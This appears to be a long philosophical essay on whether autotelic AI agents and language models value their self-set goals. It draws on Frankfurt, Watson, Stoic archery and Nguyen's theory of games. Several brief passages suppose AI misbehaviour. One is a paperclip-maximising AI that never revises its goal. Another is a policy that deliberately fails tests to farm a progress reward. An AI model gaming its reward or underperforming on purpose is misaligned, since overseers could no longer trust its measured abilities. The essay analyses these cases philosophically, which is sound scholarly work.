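A thermostat clearly doesn't value its set temperature as an end, and a definition under which it did would be useless for distinguishing between machines. A cup of hot tea held against a thermostat will make it switch off the heating in a freezing room, because it responds only to the signal from its sensor. If it were wired to a cooler by mistake, it would keep signalling for heat as the room got colder. The set temperature doesn't compete with any other goal, and the thermostat makes no choices about its future.

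The unwilling addict, from an earlier paper of Frankfurt's, takes a drug and hates taking it. He wants the real drug and does what will get it, and he may crave it in most situations. But when he books himself into a clinic, he is arranging a future without the drug, so the drug fails the fourth condition, even though he may still cancel the appointment on a bad evening. Watson describes desires that colour a person's judgement only while they last, and that the person regrets in a cool moment. If the drug seems worth having to the addict only while he craves it, its weight comes and goes with the craving.

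A more serious version of the problem involves an addict whose craving influences all his plans. Year after year he sabotages his own treatment to protect his supply, and he detests himself for it. He seems to meet all four conditions, yet neither Watson nor Frankfurt would say that he values the drug.

Suppose a soldier has orders to hold a bridge. If he only wants to stay out of trouble, and his officer will believe whatever he reports by radio, he can go to sleep and report that all is well. He doesn't care what happens to the bridge. A soldier who values obedience needs the bridge to hold for as long as the order stands, and will leave without regret when the order changes. Holding the bridge is an instrumental end for him. A soldier who cares about the town behind him, and believes it depends on the bridge, will argue if he is ordered to withdraw. On a quiet night, an observer might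 see no difference between the last two soldiers.

The soldiers help clarify a disagreement about AI agents that carry out instructions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) concludes that an agent asked to plan a poetry reading or design an app is "surely best described as having its own goals", because it divides the task into subgoals and may delegate some of them, so its goals are not a copy of the user's goals or plans. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) holds that such agents act for an external purpose that is meaningful to somebody else. Both descriptions could fit the obedient soldier, who decides for himself where to put the sandbags but has no interest in the bridge beyond his orders. An agent's ability to make its own plans therefore doesn't show which kind of soldier it resembles.

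The last case is a woman whose parents brought her up to be honest. She checks that what she says is true, she is honest with strangers as well as friends, and she turns down a job that would train her to mislead people. Honesty meets all four conditions, and none of them depends on where an end came from. Being brought up to have an end also doesn't guarantee that a person values it. Watson describes a person who remains averse to divorce although she sees no justification for staying married, and he counts the aversion as a leftover of her upbringing rather than one of her values. Frankfurt rejects Aristotle's idea that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to produce them. He looks instead at whether a person now takes responsibility for her attitudes by accepting them as her own.

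### Is the right organisation enough?

A functionalist about valuing would say that any system organised in the right way has valued ends, whatever it is made of. The case for this view starts from how people attribute ends to one another. They conclude that a medic wants her patient to live without inspecting her neurons. The conclusion explains what she has done and lets others predict that she will distrust a faulty monitor and refuse a course that would make her indifferent. If the same explanations and predictions worked for a machine, anyone who still denied that it valued the outcome would need a better reason than that it is a machine.

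Butlin's paper is an example of such an inquiry. He starts with the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, which both kinds of machine learning satisfy because both produce systems that learn to respond selectively to their inputs. He then looks for a further difference in how the systems work, and finds that they differ in their sensitivity to consequences.

The self-detesting addict is the hardest case for the functionalist. His craving has the organisation that the four conditions require, but something is still missing for him to value what he craves. A functionalist can reasonably reply that he lacks further organisation, such as a part of him that evaluates his ends and could disown the craving. But a functionalist who says this concedes that the four conditions do not capture everything people mean by valuing.

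### The power to endorse or revise an end

On a more demanding view, an agent values an end only if it can reflect on that end and either endorse it or give it up. Wolfhart Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that machines could one day do this. He is writing about autonomy in Kant's sense, the capacity to choose one's own goal or principle, and does not offer a theory of valuing. But his argument is easy to extend to valuing, because an end that an agent could never question looks rather like the set temperature on a thermostat.

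Totschnig's opponents, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, rely on what he calls the finality argument. A rational agent judges every possible action by its current final goal. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so a rational agent will never change it. In Bostrom's illustration, an AI with the final goal of making paper clips becomes far more intelligent than any human but keeps that goal, and eventually turns the whole universe into paper clips.

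Totschnig replies that an agent's goals are not separate from its understanding of the world, because that understanding determines what the goals mean. For example, an AI with the goal of making paper clips might use up all the paper, and everyone who might have clipped it, in making them. It would then have to decide whether the objects it makes still count as paper clips. A technical definition would not settle such questions permanently, because its terms rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Chemists once explained burning by a supposed substance called phlogiston, and someone who received an order involving phlogiston today would have to decide how to interpret it.

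He then argues that understanding also determines whether the agent accepts the goal. An AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, and would know that an agent has reason to pursue a goal only because of some value the goal serves. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised.

This step is doubtful. A historian can understand why an insult obliged an eighteenth-century officer to fight a duel without feeling obliged to fight anyone. An AI might likewise understand that its goal serves no value and pursue it anyway. Watson contrasts two views of practical reasoning. One, which he associates with Hume, is that we use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not what to want. The other, which he takes from Plato, is that judging something to be good is itself a source of motivation. The finality argument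 assumes something like Hume's view, while Totschnig's argument requires something like Plato's. Engineers might be able to build machines that fit either view.

Totschnig wrote that the systems of 2020 understood only a particular domain, such as road traffic. Today's language models don't fit that description, because they can discuss the justification of goals at length. That ability doesn't establish whether such a discussion would lead them to adopt or abandon a goal.

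There is also reason to doubt that the power to revise final goals is what matters. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis replies to Totschnig by describing a machine that always seeks the good of humanity but takes up or drops lesser goals, such as making paper clips, as circumstances require. She says it isn't clear that its unchanging highest goal leaves it with only weak autonomy. She adds that no agent has a perfect model of the world, so an agent might alter its final goal by mistake. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest that an AI might alter its final goal on purpose to cooperate or bargain better. In both cases, the agent changes its goal without finding the old one unworthy. Some agents can also reflect on an end without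 being able to revise it. As Frankfurt observes, people can't stop loving by deciding to, yet nobody would infer from this that parents don't value their children.

That leaves endorsement, which also has a problem. In his earlier work, Frankfurt held that a person identifies with a desire by having a higher-order desire that it should move him to act. Watson objects that this only adds another desire to the conflict and gives none of them special authority. Frankfurt had answered that a decisive commitment ends the series of higher-order desires, but Watson finds this arbitrary. Engineers who wanted a machine to endorse its goals would face the same objection. They could add a component that scores the machine's goals and suppresses those with low scores, but it is unclear why the scores would be any more the machine's own than the goals they rate. Watson instead treats endorsement as a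 judgement about what is worth doing. On his account, people who judge an action worth doing will normally also want the desire to do it to prevail, but the judgement comes first.

### A life that can go badly

Pär Segerdahl (2022), commenting on Totschnig's article, wonders whether it makes sense to try to project the right human self-image onto future AI. Enactive theorists, who hold that minds arise from how living things actively engage with their surroundings, start instead from what any organism must do to stay alive.

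Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton's *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity* introduces the idea with an imaginary interrogation of The Painting Fool, a program whose developers hope that people will one day take it seriously as an artist. Asked why it painted a portrait in a certain way, the program could truthfully answer that a newspaper article had set its simulated mood. Asked why it was reading the newspaper, it could answer that its programmer told it to, so that it would have a backstory and appear more creative. Such explanations always end with the designer's purposes.

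In their view, giving the program a drive such as curiosity or learning progress doesn't solve the problem, because one can still ask why *this* agent should seek out new experiences instead of hiding in a dark room. The objection applies directly to systems like CURIOUS.

Guckelsberger and colleagues take their answer from Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, who draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas. A living thing, unlike a stone, has to keep acting on its surroundings to go on existing. Food is therefore good for it and poison bad for it, whatever anyone else wants. Froese and Ziemke hold that an agent has goals of its own only if it continually produces and maintains itself and can adapt to what threatens it.

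Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, divide the issue into two questions: whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standards it uses are its own. They answer no to both for supervised learning and for large language models, which they say cannot evaluate their outputs without external signals. They think reinforcement learning comes closer to the enactive picture, but warn against treating the two as equivalent. The questions need separate answers because an agent such as an autotelic robot arm can score its own attempts, but usually does so by its engineers' standards.

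The enactive view is attractive because it ends the chain of "why?" questions in something the agent has at stake. One objection is that natural selection gave organisms their concern with survival, much as engineers give machines their goals. An enactivist can reply that a goal's origin doesn't matter, only whether failure harms the agent. A bacterium that fails to find food dies, whereas a robot arm that drops its block is no worse off.

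The view less clearly explains most of what people value. A medic who runs into a burning building to reach a stranger risks the existence that is supposed to ground her values. Self-maintenance doesn't explain why the stranger's life should matter more to her than her own safety, though it may explain why anything matters to a creature at all. Guckelsberger and colleagues leave the step from their minimal model to human creativity for further research, and share Froese and Ziemke's caution that their conditions may not be sufficient. Enactivists also disagree with Frankfurt about the insect escaping the hand. They consider the escape a clear case of acting for an end of one's own, while he thinks it involves no end at all.

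### A thin sense and a thick sense

The four conditions don't capture the difference between the self-detesting addict and the honest woman, so it helps to distinguish two senses of valuing. An agent values an outcome in the thin sense if the outcome meets the four conditions, and in the thick sense if the agent also endorses it. An agent endorses an outcome if, when it considers the outcome, it judges it worth pursuing and is committed to pursuing it. The judgement comes from Watson and the commitment from Frankfurt. Thick valuing requires that the agent can consider its ends, but not that it can give them up.

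The addict values his drug only in the thin sense, while the woman values honesty in both senses. Endorsement requires some inclination to act, since Watson notes that a supposed evaluation that never inclined a person to act would not be her evaluation. Someone who praises honesty but lies whenever it suits him does not value honesty in either sense. Valuing comes in many degrees between these extremes, because an outcome can have more or less stable weight and a person can live up to her judgements more or less often.

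Neither sense requires the agent to be alive. An enactivist could agree that a machine values something in the thin sense and still deny that anything can go well or badly for the machine itself. Calling an end thinly valued describes how it affects the agent's behaviour and choices, which experiments can investigate. Thick valuing is harder to establish, especially in language models. A person's calm explanation of what she stands for is usually decent evidence of what she endorses. But a language model has learned from countless such explanations and can write one for almost any end, including ends that don't influence what it does.

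## Pursuing a target without valuing the outcome

A person can try as hard as they can to reach a target without valuing it in either the thin or the thick sense. Stoic philosophers thought that a wise person would live her whole life this way. Cicero explains their view in *De Finibus* (45 BC) with the example of a man aiming a spear or an arrow at a mark. The man's ultimate end is to do all he can to aim straight. Hitting the mark is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired", so if the wind carries a perfectly aimed shot wide, he has still achieved everything he wanted.

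Commentators often describe this archer with two Greek words. His *skopos*, or target, is the mark, and his *telos*, or the end he acts for the sake of, is to shoot well. Jacob Klein (2014), in *Of Archery and Virtue*, doubts that the Stoics used the words this way. He argues that in their texts the skopos is happiness itself, which the wise person never misses. Even if Klein is right, the distinction is useful because it separates the Stoic archer from an ordinary one, who shoots in order to hit the mark.

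The Stoics needed the distinction because they held that virtue is the only good and is enough for happiness. They called health and wealth "indifferent", yet held that a virtuous person looks after her health and property. *Stoic Values* presents this as one of the most puzzling parts of their position, since virtue then consists partly in choosing things that make no difference to how good a life is.

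Klein explains that a rational Stoic doctor does everything in her power to cure her patient because her art requires it, but she doesn't desire the cure, since desiring it would be a mistake about what is good. On this view, an ideal medic would care about the man on the pavement no more than the trainee cares about the mannequin, and would work just as hard to save him. Such a medic isn't obviously impossible, though most people would find that indifference chilling.

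### Carneades' dilemma

Carneades (214–129 BC), a sceptic in the school Plato founded, attacked the Stoics on this point. He argued that every skill aims at a result outside itself, as medicine aims at health, and that this result justifies practising the skill. The Stoics said that virtue is the skill of living. If so, virtue must aim at outside results such as health and wealth, and those results must be worth having.

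As Klein reconstructs the argument, this leaves the Stoics with two options. They can include the results in happiness alongside virtue, and give up the claim that virtue is enough for happiness. Or they can admit that rational action has two ends, and give up the claim that everything a rational person does serves a single one. Carneades accused them of having quietly taken the second option. Cicero uses the example of the archer to answer that charge, and introduces it with a warning not to infer that there are two ultimate goods.

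Carneades may not have believed his own premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how sceptics of his school drew out difficulties in an opponent's position without adopting one of their own. But we still need to explain why an archer who doesn't want to hit the mark would aim at it and not at the grass.

Klein replies that the Stoics denied that a skill must get its value from an outside result. He thinks they never meant to compare virtue with ordinary archery, and that the comparison probably came from Carneades. The Stoics' own models were acting and dancing, where the performance is the point, and ball games. The Stoic teacher Epictetus compared Socrates on trial to a man playing ball, with prison, exile and poison as the ball. Socrates handled it skilfully while treating it as only a ball.

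Games are a better example than dancing for answering the question about the grass. A ball player has to chase the ball, and its position guides everything she does. She needs that target to have something to do well, but the value of the game doesn't depend on the value of getting the ball anywhere.

Klein argues against what he describes as the scholarly consensus, and he admits that the Latin of the archer passage may be corrupt, so his historical reading is open to dispute. His philosophical point doesn't depend on that reading. Games show that it can be reasonable to pursue a worthless target, though they don't show that a patient's life is such a target.

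### What a game player wants

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A marathon runner is trying to get to the finish line, but she won't take a taxi. C. Thi Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, sets out Suits's fuller definition, which has four parts:

1. The *pre-lusory goal* is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning how to bring it about, such as a ball going through a hoop. ("Lusory" comes from the Latin for play.)
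2. The *constitutive rules* forbid the more efficient ways of bringing it about. Basketball players can't use a ladder.
3. The *lusory goal* is to bring about that state of affairs by the means the rules allow.
4. The *lusory attitude* is the player's reason for accepting the goal and the rules, which is that they make the activity possible.

Suits's player chooses an end because she wants to go through the means of reaching it, whereas people ordinarily choose means for the sake of an end. Suits thought his definition covered all games. Nguyen thinks it leaves out some, such as storytelling games, and treats it as a description of one important kind of play.

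Nguyen then distinguishes two reasons for playing. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for something that follows, such as prize money. A striving player takes on an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. She may enjoy the struggle itself or want something it produces. Someone who runs marathons for her health is a striving player, because the running does her good wherever she finishes. Similarly, the first-aid trainee takes on the goal of reviving the mannequin for what the attempt will teach her. Many people play for both reasons at once.

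Nguyen calls the striving player's interest in winning a "disposable end", a goal that a person adopts temporarily. In his example, players win a board game by collecting the most green tokens. They don't want the tokens before the game, may struggle to get them during it, and sweep them into a plastic bag afterwards.

### The free lessons

Nguyen argues that a player can try hard to win without valuing the win itself. His main evidence comes from his racquetball games with his wife, which he took up for health and enjoyment. He can enjoy a game only if he tries wholeheartedly to win it. Suppose the two of them are evenly matched, and a professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player, who plays for the sake of winning, should certainly accept, he says. But it would make sense for Nguyen to refuse, because the lessons would make the games lopsided and spoil them.

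The example bears on the fourth condition for a valued end, which concerns an agent's choices about its own future. Nguyen does everything he can to win during a match, but off the court he turns down the chance to become someone who wins more often. An observer who watched only the matches could not tell him apart from a man who longed to win against his wife.

Refusing the lessons doesn't prove that a man doesn't value winning, though. He might badly want to win but refuse them because he wants even more for his wife to enjoy herself. To show that he doesn't value winning, one would have to know that the missed victories didn't count with him at all, even as a loss worth accepting. In Nguyen's second example, a host starts a game of charades to get awkward guests talking, but it makes them bicker. When he calls it off, winning seems pointless to him, rather than valuable but outweighed.

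Accepting the lessons wouldn't prove that a player values winning, either. Nguyen notes that striving players sometimes have good reason to train, because games such as chess and go become more interesting as a player improves. So the test is more informative when a player refuses than when he accepts.

### Games that are best when you fail

Nguyen also discusses what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if you try to win and are most fun when you fail. In one of them, players put paper bags over their heads and stumble about trying to pull off each other's bags. Anyone who loses a bag is out. The last player left has won but keeps groping around an empty floor while the others try not to laugh. The best part is seeing how long the winner takes to notice.

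People who play these games generally hope to fail in a funny way, but failing is only funny if they are trying to succeed. The end that guides each move therefore conflicts with their reason for playing. This counts against a simpler explanation of striving play, which is that players merely focus for a while on an end they already had.

The trainee's exercise can work the same way. An instructor may choose a scenario that the trainee is likely to get wrong, because the mistake will teach her more than another success. But the mistake will teach her little unless she is really trying to get the scenario right.

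### Is winning a real end?

A striving player can't keep her purpose in mind the whole time. Nguyen describes a ten-year-old who so enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly that he kept giving his father money so the game wouldn't end. This was a sensible way to prolong the struggle, but it ruined the contest. A player who wants an absorbing game has to treat winning almost as a final end while the game lasts.

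Nguyen's explanation is that people can set up a temporary agency inside their overall agency. Players care only about winning within the temporary agency, but they use their overall agency to check now and then whether the game is still worth playing, and will stop if the fire alarm rings.

Nguyen argues that the striving player is not just pretending to want to win, because pretenders act differently. A con man who feigns love for a millionaire does what will convince her that he loves her, which may be bad for her. Children who pretend that tree stumps are bears run from one stump towards the next, when they could escape all the bears by leaving the woods. The striving player, by contrast, makes the moves that will win.

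The philosopher Elijah Millgram raises another objection. In his example, a car salesman takes a pill that makes him want a moonroof, because enthusiasm will help him sell moonroofs. When he later leaves the job and can buy one at a discount, he remembers why he took the pill and doesn't buy it. Millgram concludes that a desire adopted because it is useful isn't a real desire. Nguyen answers that the salesman only needed to have the desire, but a game player needs to act on hers, because there is no struggle unless she tries to win. Her reason for wanting to win is therefore also a reason to try.

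Elisabeth Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, thinks this doesn't defeat the pretence view. Its supporters can accept everything Nguyen says about the player's racing pulse and determined moves, and still hold that she is pretending to want to win, much as a cinema-goer's fear of a monster is make-believe. Their account is also simpler, because it requires one agent instead of two. Camp can't see which side has the burden of proof, or what proof either could give.

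She nevertheless advises Nguyen to kehis view that winning is a real, temporary goal, because she rejects the assumption he shares with his opponents that players keep their motives in a game separate from the rest of their lives. In her experience, even skilled and engaged players keep noticing how the others feel, and this affects which moves appeal to them. When players become completely absorbed in a game, they may have slipped from striving into achievement play. The effects of playing can also outlast the game. Someone who plays Monopoly only to placate a child may become more disposed to notice chances to exploit other people's financial troubles.

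The dispute about pretence makes little difference to whether a player values winning, because on both accounts she can try her hardest to win without caring about it in any lasting way. The leakage Camp describes matters more. If Camp is right, people put ends away with varying success, and an end someone took up for practice can stay with them.

Thomas Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, doubts that a temporary interest in winning is enough for some kinds of striving. Golfers love facing pressure late in a big tournament, and that pressure is part of the struggle. But most people can't feel it unless something more is at stake, such as money or a career. So most players who seek this kind of struggle care about winning for reasons that last beyond the game.

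Hurka also doubts that two layers of agency can operate at once. When the basketball player Kawhi Leonard takes a last-second shot that could decide a playoff series, he can think only about the rim and the defender's hand, and any reflection on the experience has to come later. This is a problem mainly for Nguyen's view that people often play to appreciate their own activity as they would a work of art. It is less of a problem for the idea that players stay alert for a fire alarm in the background, because that takes much less attention.

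Hurka thinks serious games are valuable because they let people achieve difficult things. He imagines a machine that gives someone all the experiences of climbing a hard rock face while she sits motionless. He thinks she would miss most of what makes climbing worthwhile. If he is right, players have a stake in actually meeting the challenge, though Nguyen's striving player doesn't strictly need that stake. Hurka still agrees that a ball being in a hole is trivial in itself.

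His point about pressure weakens one inference. If people usually can't exert themselves in a contest unless something is at stake, then a person who is visibly straining probably cares about more than the struggle. But this reasoning depends on what people need in order to exert themselves. A robot arm's policy computes its next action in the same way whether or not anything is at stake, so its persistence isn't even weak evidence that it values the outcome.

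### Does the agent value learning?

A robot arm that practises pushing blocks resembles a striving player in three ways. Its target lapses when the episode ends, a failed attempt can be as useful as a successful one, and the outcome it aims at has no value in itself. An engineer could put the red block on its spot by hand in a second, but she has no reason to, just as a basketball player has no reason to use a ladder to reach the hoop.

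The striving player values the struggle, or what she gets out of it. It is tempting to say that an autotelic agent likewise values learning. The argument would go like this:

1. An autotelic agent chooses its goals for the sake of learning progress.
2. Whatever a chooser picks goals for is one of the chooser's ends.
3. So learning is one of the agent's ends.

This is a good way to reason about people. If a man chooses his sports for the exercise, then exercise is one of his ends, even if he never thinks about it while playing.

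The problem is the phrase "for the sake of". In CURIOUS, a fixed formula determines which cube-moving goals the arm practises. We can say the formula selects goals for learning progress, meaning that it measures learning progress, but it doesn't follow that anything in the formula is trying to bring about learning. Colas and his colleagues wrote the formula because they wanted efficient training, so premise 2, applied to them, correctly implies that learning was one of *their* ends. Similarly, an instructor may pick every exercise for its educational value while the trainee only wants the certificate.

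The formula also falls well short of the conditions for a valued end. It only changes how often each family of goals comes up, in response to measured success rates, even when those rates change only by chance. It makes no choices about its own future. It can't look for a better training method or object when someone shortens the training, as a person who valued learning might.

The policy is no better a candidate, because CURIOUS rewards it for reaching targets whether or not they were good ones to practise on. An arm that pushed a cube perfectly for the thousandth time would get the same reward as before while learning nothing.

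A defender of the argument could reply that this divides the agent up unfairly. No single part of a person's brain values exercise either, and the part that chooses a sport isn't the part that swings the racquet. On this view, the agent should be judged as a whole system, and that system does seek out whatever it can learn from.

This is a fair reply, so where the formula is located can't settle the question. Copying the same arithmetic into the policy's own code wouldn't by itself give the system an end. But looking at the whole system doesn't show that learning is one of its ends, because the whole system can do no more for its own learning than the formula can. A person who values exercise will climb the stairs when the lift is working, find another court when hers closes, and complain about an injury that keeps her at home. Because she pursues exercise in so many ways, saying that exercise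 is one of her ends explains more than saying that she follows a rule for choosing sports. CURIOUS does nothing to further its own learning that its rule for choosing goals doesn't already explain.

Engineers often remove the goal sampler when they deploy a trained agent. The deployed agent then has no mechanism for seeking out things to learn, so it gives no reason to attribute that end to it. The removal is weaker evidence about the agent during training, since players also drop their disposable ends after a game, and they still wanted the tokens while they were playing. However, the host of a charades party calls off the game because it no longer serves his own purposes, whereas the agent loses its sampler because it no longer serves the engineer's.

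### When progress earns the reward

Premise 2 looks more plausible if a policy chooses the goals and is rewarded for the resulting progress. Training then reinforces choices that led to learning, so the policy's choices come to depend on their consequences, unlike those of a fixed formula. If sufficiently capable, such a policy might find several ways to promote its own progress.

But even here, "learning" could refer to at least three different ends. The trainee wants to *be able* to save a life, and would be happy to wake up tomorrow with the skill. Another person might want to *keep improving*, and would be disappointed to wake up with it. A third might only want the *measured score* to keep changing.

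Suppose engineers rewarded a policy for the size of each change in its success rate at pushing a cube. A policy whose success rate rose from 0 to 0.9 and stayed there would collect 0.9 in total. If it instead let the rate fall to 0.5 and climb back to 0.9, it would collect another 0.4 each way, and it could repeat this forever. If the engineers counted only improvements, it would still collect 0.4 on each climb. It wouldn't have to forget anything if it could fail some of its tests on purpose. An agent that valued the score would have a reason to keep lowering and raising its success rate, but one that valued being able to push cubes would not.

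The reward may not measure progress. In *Absolute Zero*, a language model sets its own programming problems and gets the highest reward for those it usually fails to solve. If it came to value what this reward measures, it would value problems that are nearly too hard for it, even if it learned nothing from them. It would want attempts that usually fail, somewhat as the inventor of a "stupid game" wants players to try to win but enjoys the game most when they fail.

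It might not come to value that either. A reward shapes what a system does, but the system may not come to aim at the reward. A proposer could learn to favour programs with many nested loops, for example, because those have tended to score well. It would then keep writing them after they had stopped being difficult. So premise 2 fails for a fixed formula, and for a rewarded policy it assumes what the argument was supposed to establish. Whether such a policy pursues learning, a score or a habit depends on how it behaves when these would lead to different actions.

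### The player's further end

People can try hard to reach a target they wouldn't mind going without, so a machine's persistence in pursuing a target doesn't prove that it values the outcome. Nguyen's examples support this conclusion whether or not machines can play.

They don't support the further step of treating the machine as a player. Anyone who asks a striving player why she is trying to win will eventually reach something she wants, such as her health or a pleasant evening with her husband. With the robot arm, as with The Painting Fool, the same question leads to something the engineers want. It is the engineers who have Suits's lusory attitude, since they accept a pointless goal for the sake of the activity it makes possible. The arm may have no end of its own that the practice serves.

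This affects how each of them stops pursuing a target. The player stops for the fire alarm or the quarrelling guests because she has other ends that limit her interest in winning, and she keeps those ends wherever she is. The training procedure limits the arm's pursuit of a target by ending the episode and supplying a new code. If training did leave the arm with a lasting tendency to put red blocks near the edge of tables, the arm might have no other end that would give it a reason to stop.

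## How talk of self-set goals moves from one sense to the other

Researchers now apply the word "autotelic" to machines, but the word is older and did not originally mean that an agent chooses its own goals. It combines the Greek words for "self" and "end". James Mark Baldwin's *Dictionary of Philosophy and Psychology* included it in 1901, and the poet T. S. Eliot used it in his criticism.

### Three meanings of "autotelic"

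The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi made the word "autotelic" well known through his work on flow, the state that climbers, surgeons and painters describe when a hard task takes up all their attention. In 1997 he wrote that people do an autotelic activity "for its own sake because to experience it is the main goal", a definition Baumann quotes in *Autotelic Personality*.

A blog post, *Experiencing the Autotelic* (2022), reproduces two of his examples. Playing the stock market is autotelic when done to prove one's skill at forecasting, but not when done to make money, even if the player ends up with the same amount either way. Teaching children is autotelic when done for the enjoyment of their company, but not when done to turn them into good citizens. In this usage the "self" is the activity, which has its end within itself. It doesn't matter who chose the activity, so teaching can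 be autotelic even for a teacher who had no say in which class she got.

The computer scientist Luc Steels brought the word "autotelic" into robotics in 2004. In *The Architecture of Flow*, an essay on what this work could mean for education, he takes "telos" to be a driving force that comes from the individual instead of from rewards and punishments given by others, so the "self" now refers to the person.

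Steels thought that the artificial agents of the time had no overall motivation to achieve more. To be autotelic, he argued, an agent has to keep track of its own skill and estimate how challenging a situation is. From these it works out the quality of its experience, which is best when both challenge and skill are higher than the agent is used to. It needs a way to raise or lower the challenge, for example by analysing a scene in detail or only roughly. It should also disrupt its challenge levels occasionally, so that it doesn't settle into a routine that is merely good enough. When it selects an action, it has to weigh the quality of experience as well as the action's usefulness, so it will sometimes prefer a less useful action.

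This design keeps much of Csikszentmihalyi's idea, because a stand-in for the experience of an activity helps determine what the agent does, but it leaves out the enjoyment. Steels describes flow as a side effect of the model and says that his agents "simulate aspects of autotelic behaviour". He was less guarded in the title of one of his technical papers, *Autotelic Agents: Robots that have fun*.

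Colas and colleagues introduce the word "autotelic" for agents that are "intrinsically motivated to represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals". Here the "self" is the system that produces the goals, and the "telos" is a target. Their requirements weaken as the survey goes on. In their list of definitions, autotelic agents generate their own goals and learning signals, but in their framework, agents need only choose among goals that an engineer has defined.

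An agent can be autotelic in Csikszentmihalyi's sense but not in the machine-learning sense, or the other way round. A climber who loves climbing and follows whatever route her guide picks is climbing for its own sake, but she isn't choosing her goals. A trader who sets herself a new target every morning is choosing her goals, but if she cares only about the money, Csikszentmihalyi would not call her trading autotelic.

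Csikszentmihalyi also contrasted autotelic activities with ones that people do for some future benefit. Engineers build autotelic agents for such a benefit, since the agents practise now in order to have skills later. Colas and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two when they trace people's own open-ended exploration to natural selection, which favours reproductive success. A child who stacks blocks isn't aiming at reproductive success, and an agent's practice could likewise serve a purpose that is the engineers' and not the agent's. This doesn't show that the agent does anything for its own sake. The child's play is autotelic in Csikszentmihalyi's sense because she enjoys stacking blocks, or at least wants to carry on.

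### Where the commitment went

Something similar happens to the word "goal". Colas and colleagues take their definition from the psychologists Andrew Elliot and James Fryer, who in 2008 defined a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is "committed to approach or avoid". (The survey's summary of definitions leaves out "or avoid".)

They first explain what the definition implies. A goal is a mental representation, so only animate organisms that form such representations can have goals. A goal's object lies in the future, so behaviour that follows a goal is proactive. Organisms commit to their goals, so the representation directly influences what they do.

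They then translate the definition into the terms of reinforcement learning, which they say trains learning agents (organisms) to maximise (approach) a cumulative (future) reward (object). The words in brackets come from Elliot and Fryer. Shortly afterwards, they translate the mental representation as the goal's code, but they give no counterpart for "committed".

The result is the pair described earlier, a code and a scoring function. Such a pair isn't a commitment, since an engineer can write a one-line program that lists the pairs for a million block positions without any agent being committed to any of them.

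The commitment may be in the policy, which receives the code as an input and moves the arm accordingly. This would fit the survey's explanation of commitment as direct influence, but that is a weak requirement, since a speed-limit sign directly influences even a driver who has no commitment to driving slowly. People usually call someone committed if she sticks with a goal when it becomes difficult or when something more tempting comes along. The robot arm keeps aiming at the same spot until the episode ends, but only because it can't give up on that spot, and it can't turn down the next one either.

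### Agent57 and the boundary of an agent

Whether an agent's goals count as self-set also depends on what we count as part of the agent. Colas and colleagues can classify the game-playing program Agent57 as autotelic by treating the balance between its game reward and its exploration reward as a goal, and the mechanism that sets this balance as part of the agent.

This reinterpretation calls the balance between rewards a goal, although it is more like a trainee's decision about how much of the evening to spend trying things out. It also moves the boundary of the agent. We could do the reverse with CURIOUS and draw the boundary around its policy alone, which would make it an agent that receives its goals from outside. Colas and colleagues acknowledge this flexibility when they say that many existing systems count as autotelic once one includes the goal sampler in the definition of the agent.

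Suppose someone described a child and her piano teacher as a single learner. This learner would set its own goals, because it would include the teacher, who chooses the pieces. But nobody would conclude that the child had become more independent.

Some boundaries around the agent are still not arbitrary. If engineers always deploy the sampler with the policy, or if what the policy learns can change how the sampler chooses, there is a practical reason to treat the two as one agent. And when the same language model both writes problems and solves them, it would be artificial to say that the problems come from outside. In such cases the agent does select its own targets, but this leaves open whether it is committed to them.

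### An argument that proves too much

The borrowed definitions of "autotelic" and "goal" make it easy to slip into the following argument:

1. An autotelic agent generates its own goals.
2. An agent's goals are what it is committed to pursuing.
3. So an autotelic agent determines what it is committed to pursuing. In other words, it determines its own ends.

Colas and colleagues do not make this argument, but both of its premises are in their list of definitions, a few lines apart.

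The argument works only if "goal" means the same thing in both premises. If it means a code paired with a scoring function, premise 1 is true of many systems, but premise 2 is false, because a system can store or generate such pairs without being committed to anything. If it means what Elliot and Fryer meant, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 1 needs evidence that nobody has supplied. CURIOUS uses a formula to choose what the arm practises next, and showing that the formula produces commitments would take a further argument.

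A defender could instead use the survey's weaker idea of commitment, on which an agent is committed to any representation that directly influences its behaviour. Both premises would then be true, but the conclusion would be only that the agent produces the settings that control it, which is also true of a washing machine that weighs the laundry and selects its own programme.

The phrase "its own goals" makes the change of meaning harder to notice, because it can mean either goals the agent produced or goals that matter to the agent.

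### Origin and standing

It helps to separate two questions about a goal. One is its origin, meaning whether the agent set the goal or someone else did. The other is its standing, meaning whether the agent only practises with the goal or values the outcome. Each combination is possible:

| | Practised | Valued |
|---|---|---|
| Self-set | A trainee picks tonight's mannequin exercise. | A medic decides to open a free clinic in her home town. |
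| Given | An instructor tells the trainee which exercise to do. | A woman whose parents brought her up to be honest cares about honesty. |

Csikszentmihalyi's term "autotelic" described an activity in terms of what someone values, which is a matter of standing, but machine-learning researchers use it to describe the origin of an agent's goals. A reader who confuses the two senses will move an agent from the top left of the table to the top right without evidence that it values anything. CURIOUS belongs in the top left. A robot arm that practises on a fixed list of targets from its engineers belongs in the bottom left, and giving it a sampler would not move it closer to the right-hand column.

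Real cases may not fit the table neatly. Someone may choose a goal from a short list that another person drew up. A surgical resident operating under supervision is practising, but she also wants her patient to live. Separating the two questions still makes her case easier to describe.

### Endorsement and authorship

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from research they began in the 1970s, also separates a goal's origin from its standing. In this theory, motivation is autonomous when a person endorses what she is doing, and she can come to endorse a goal that somebody else gave her.

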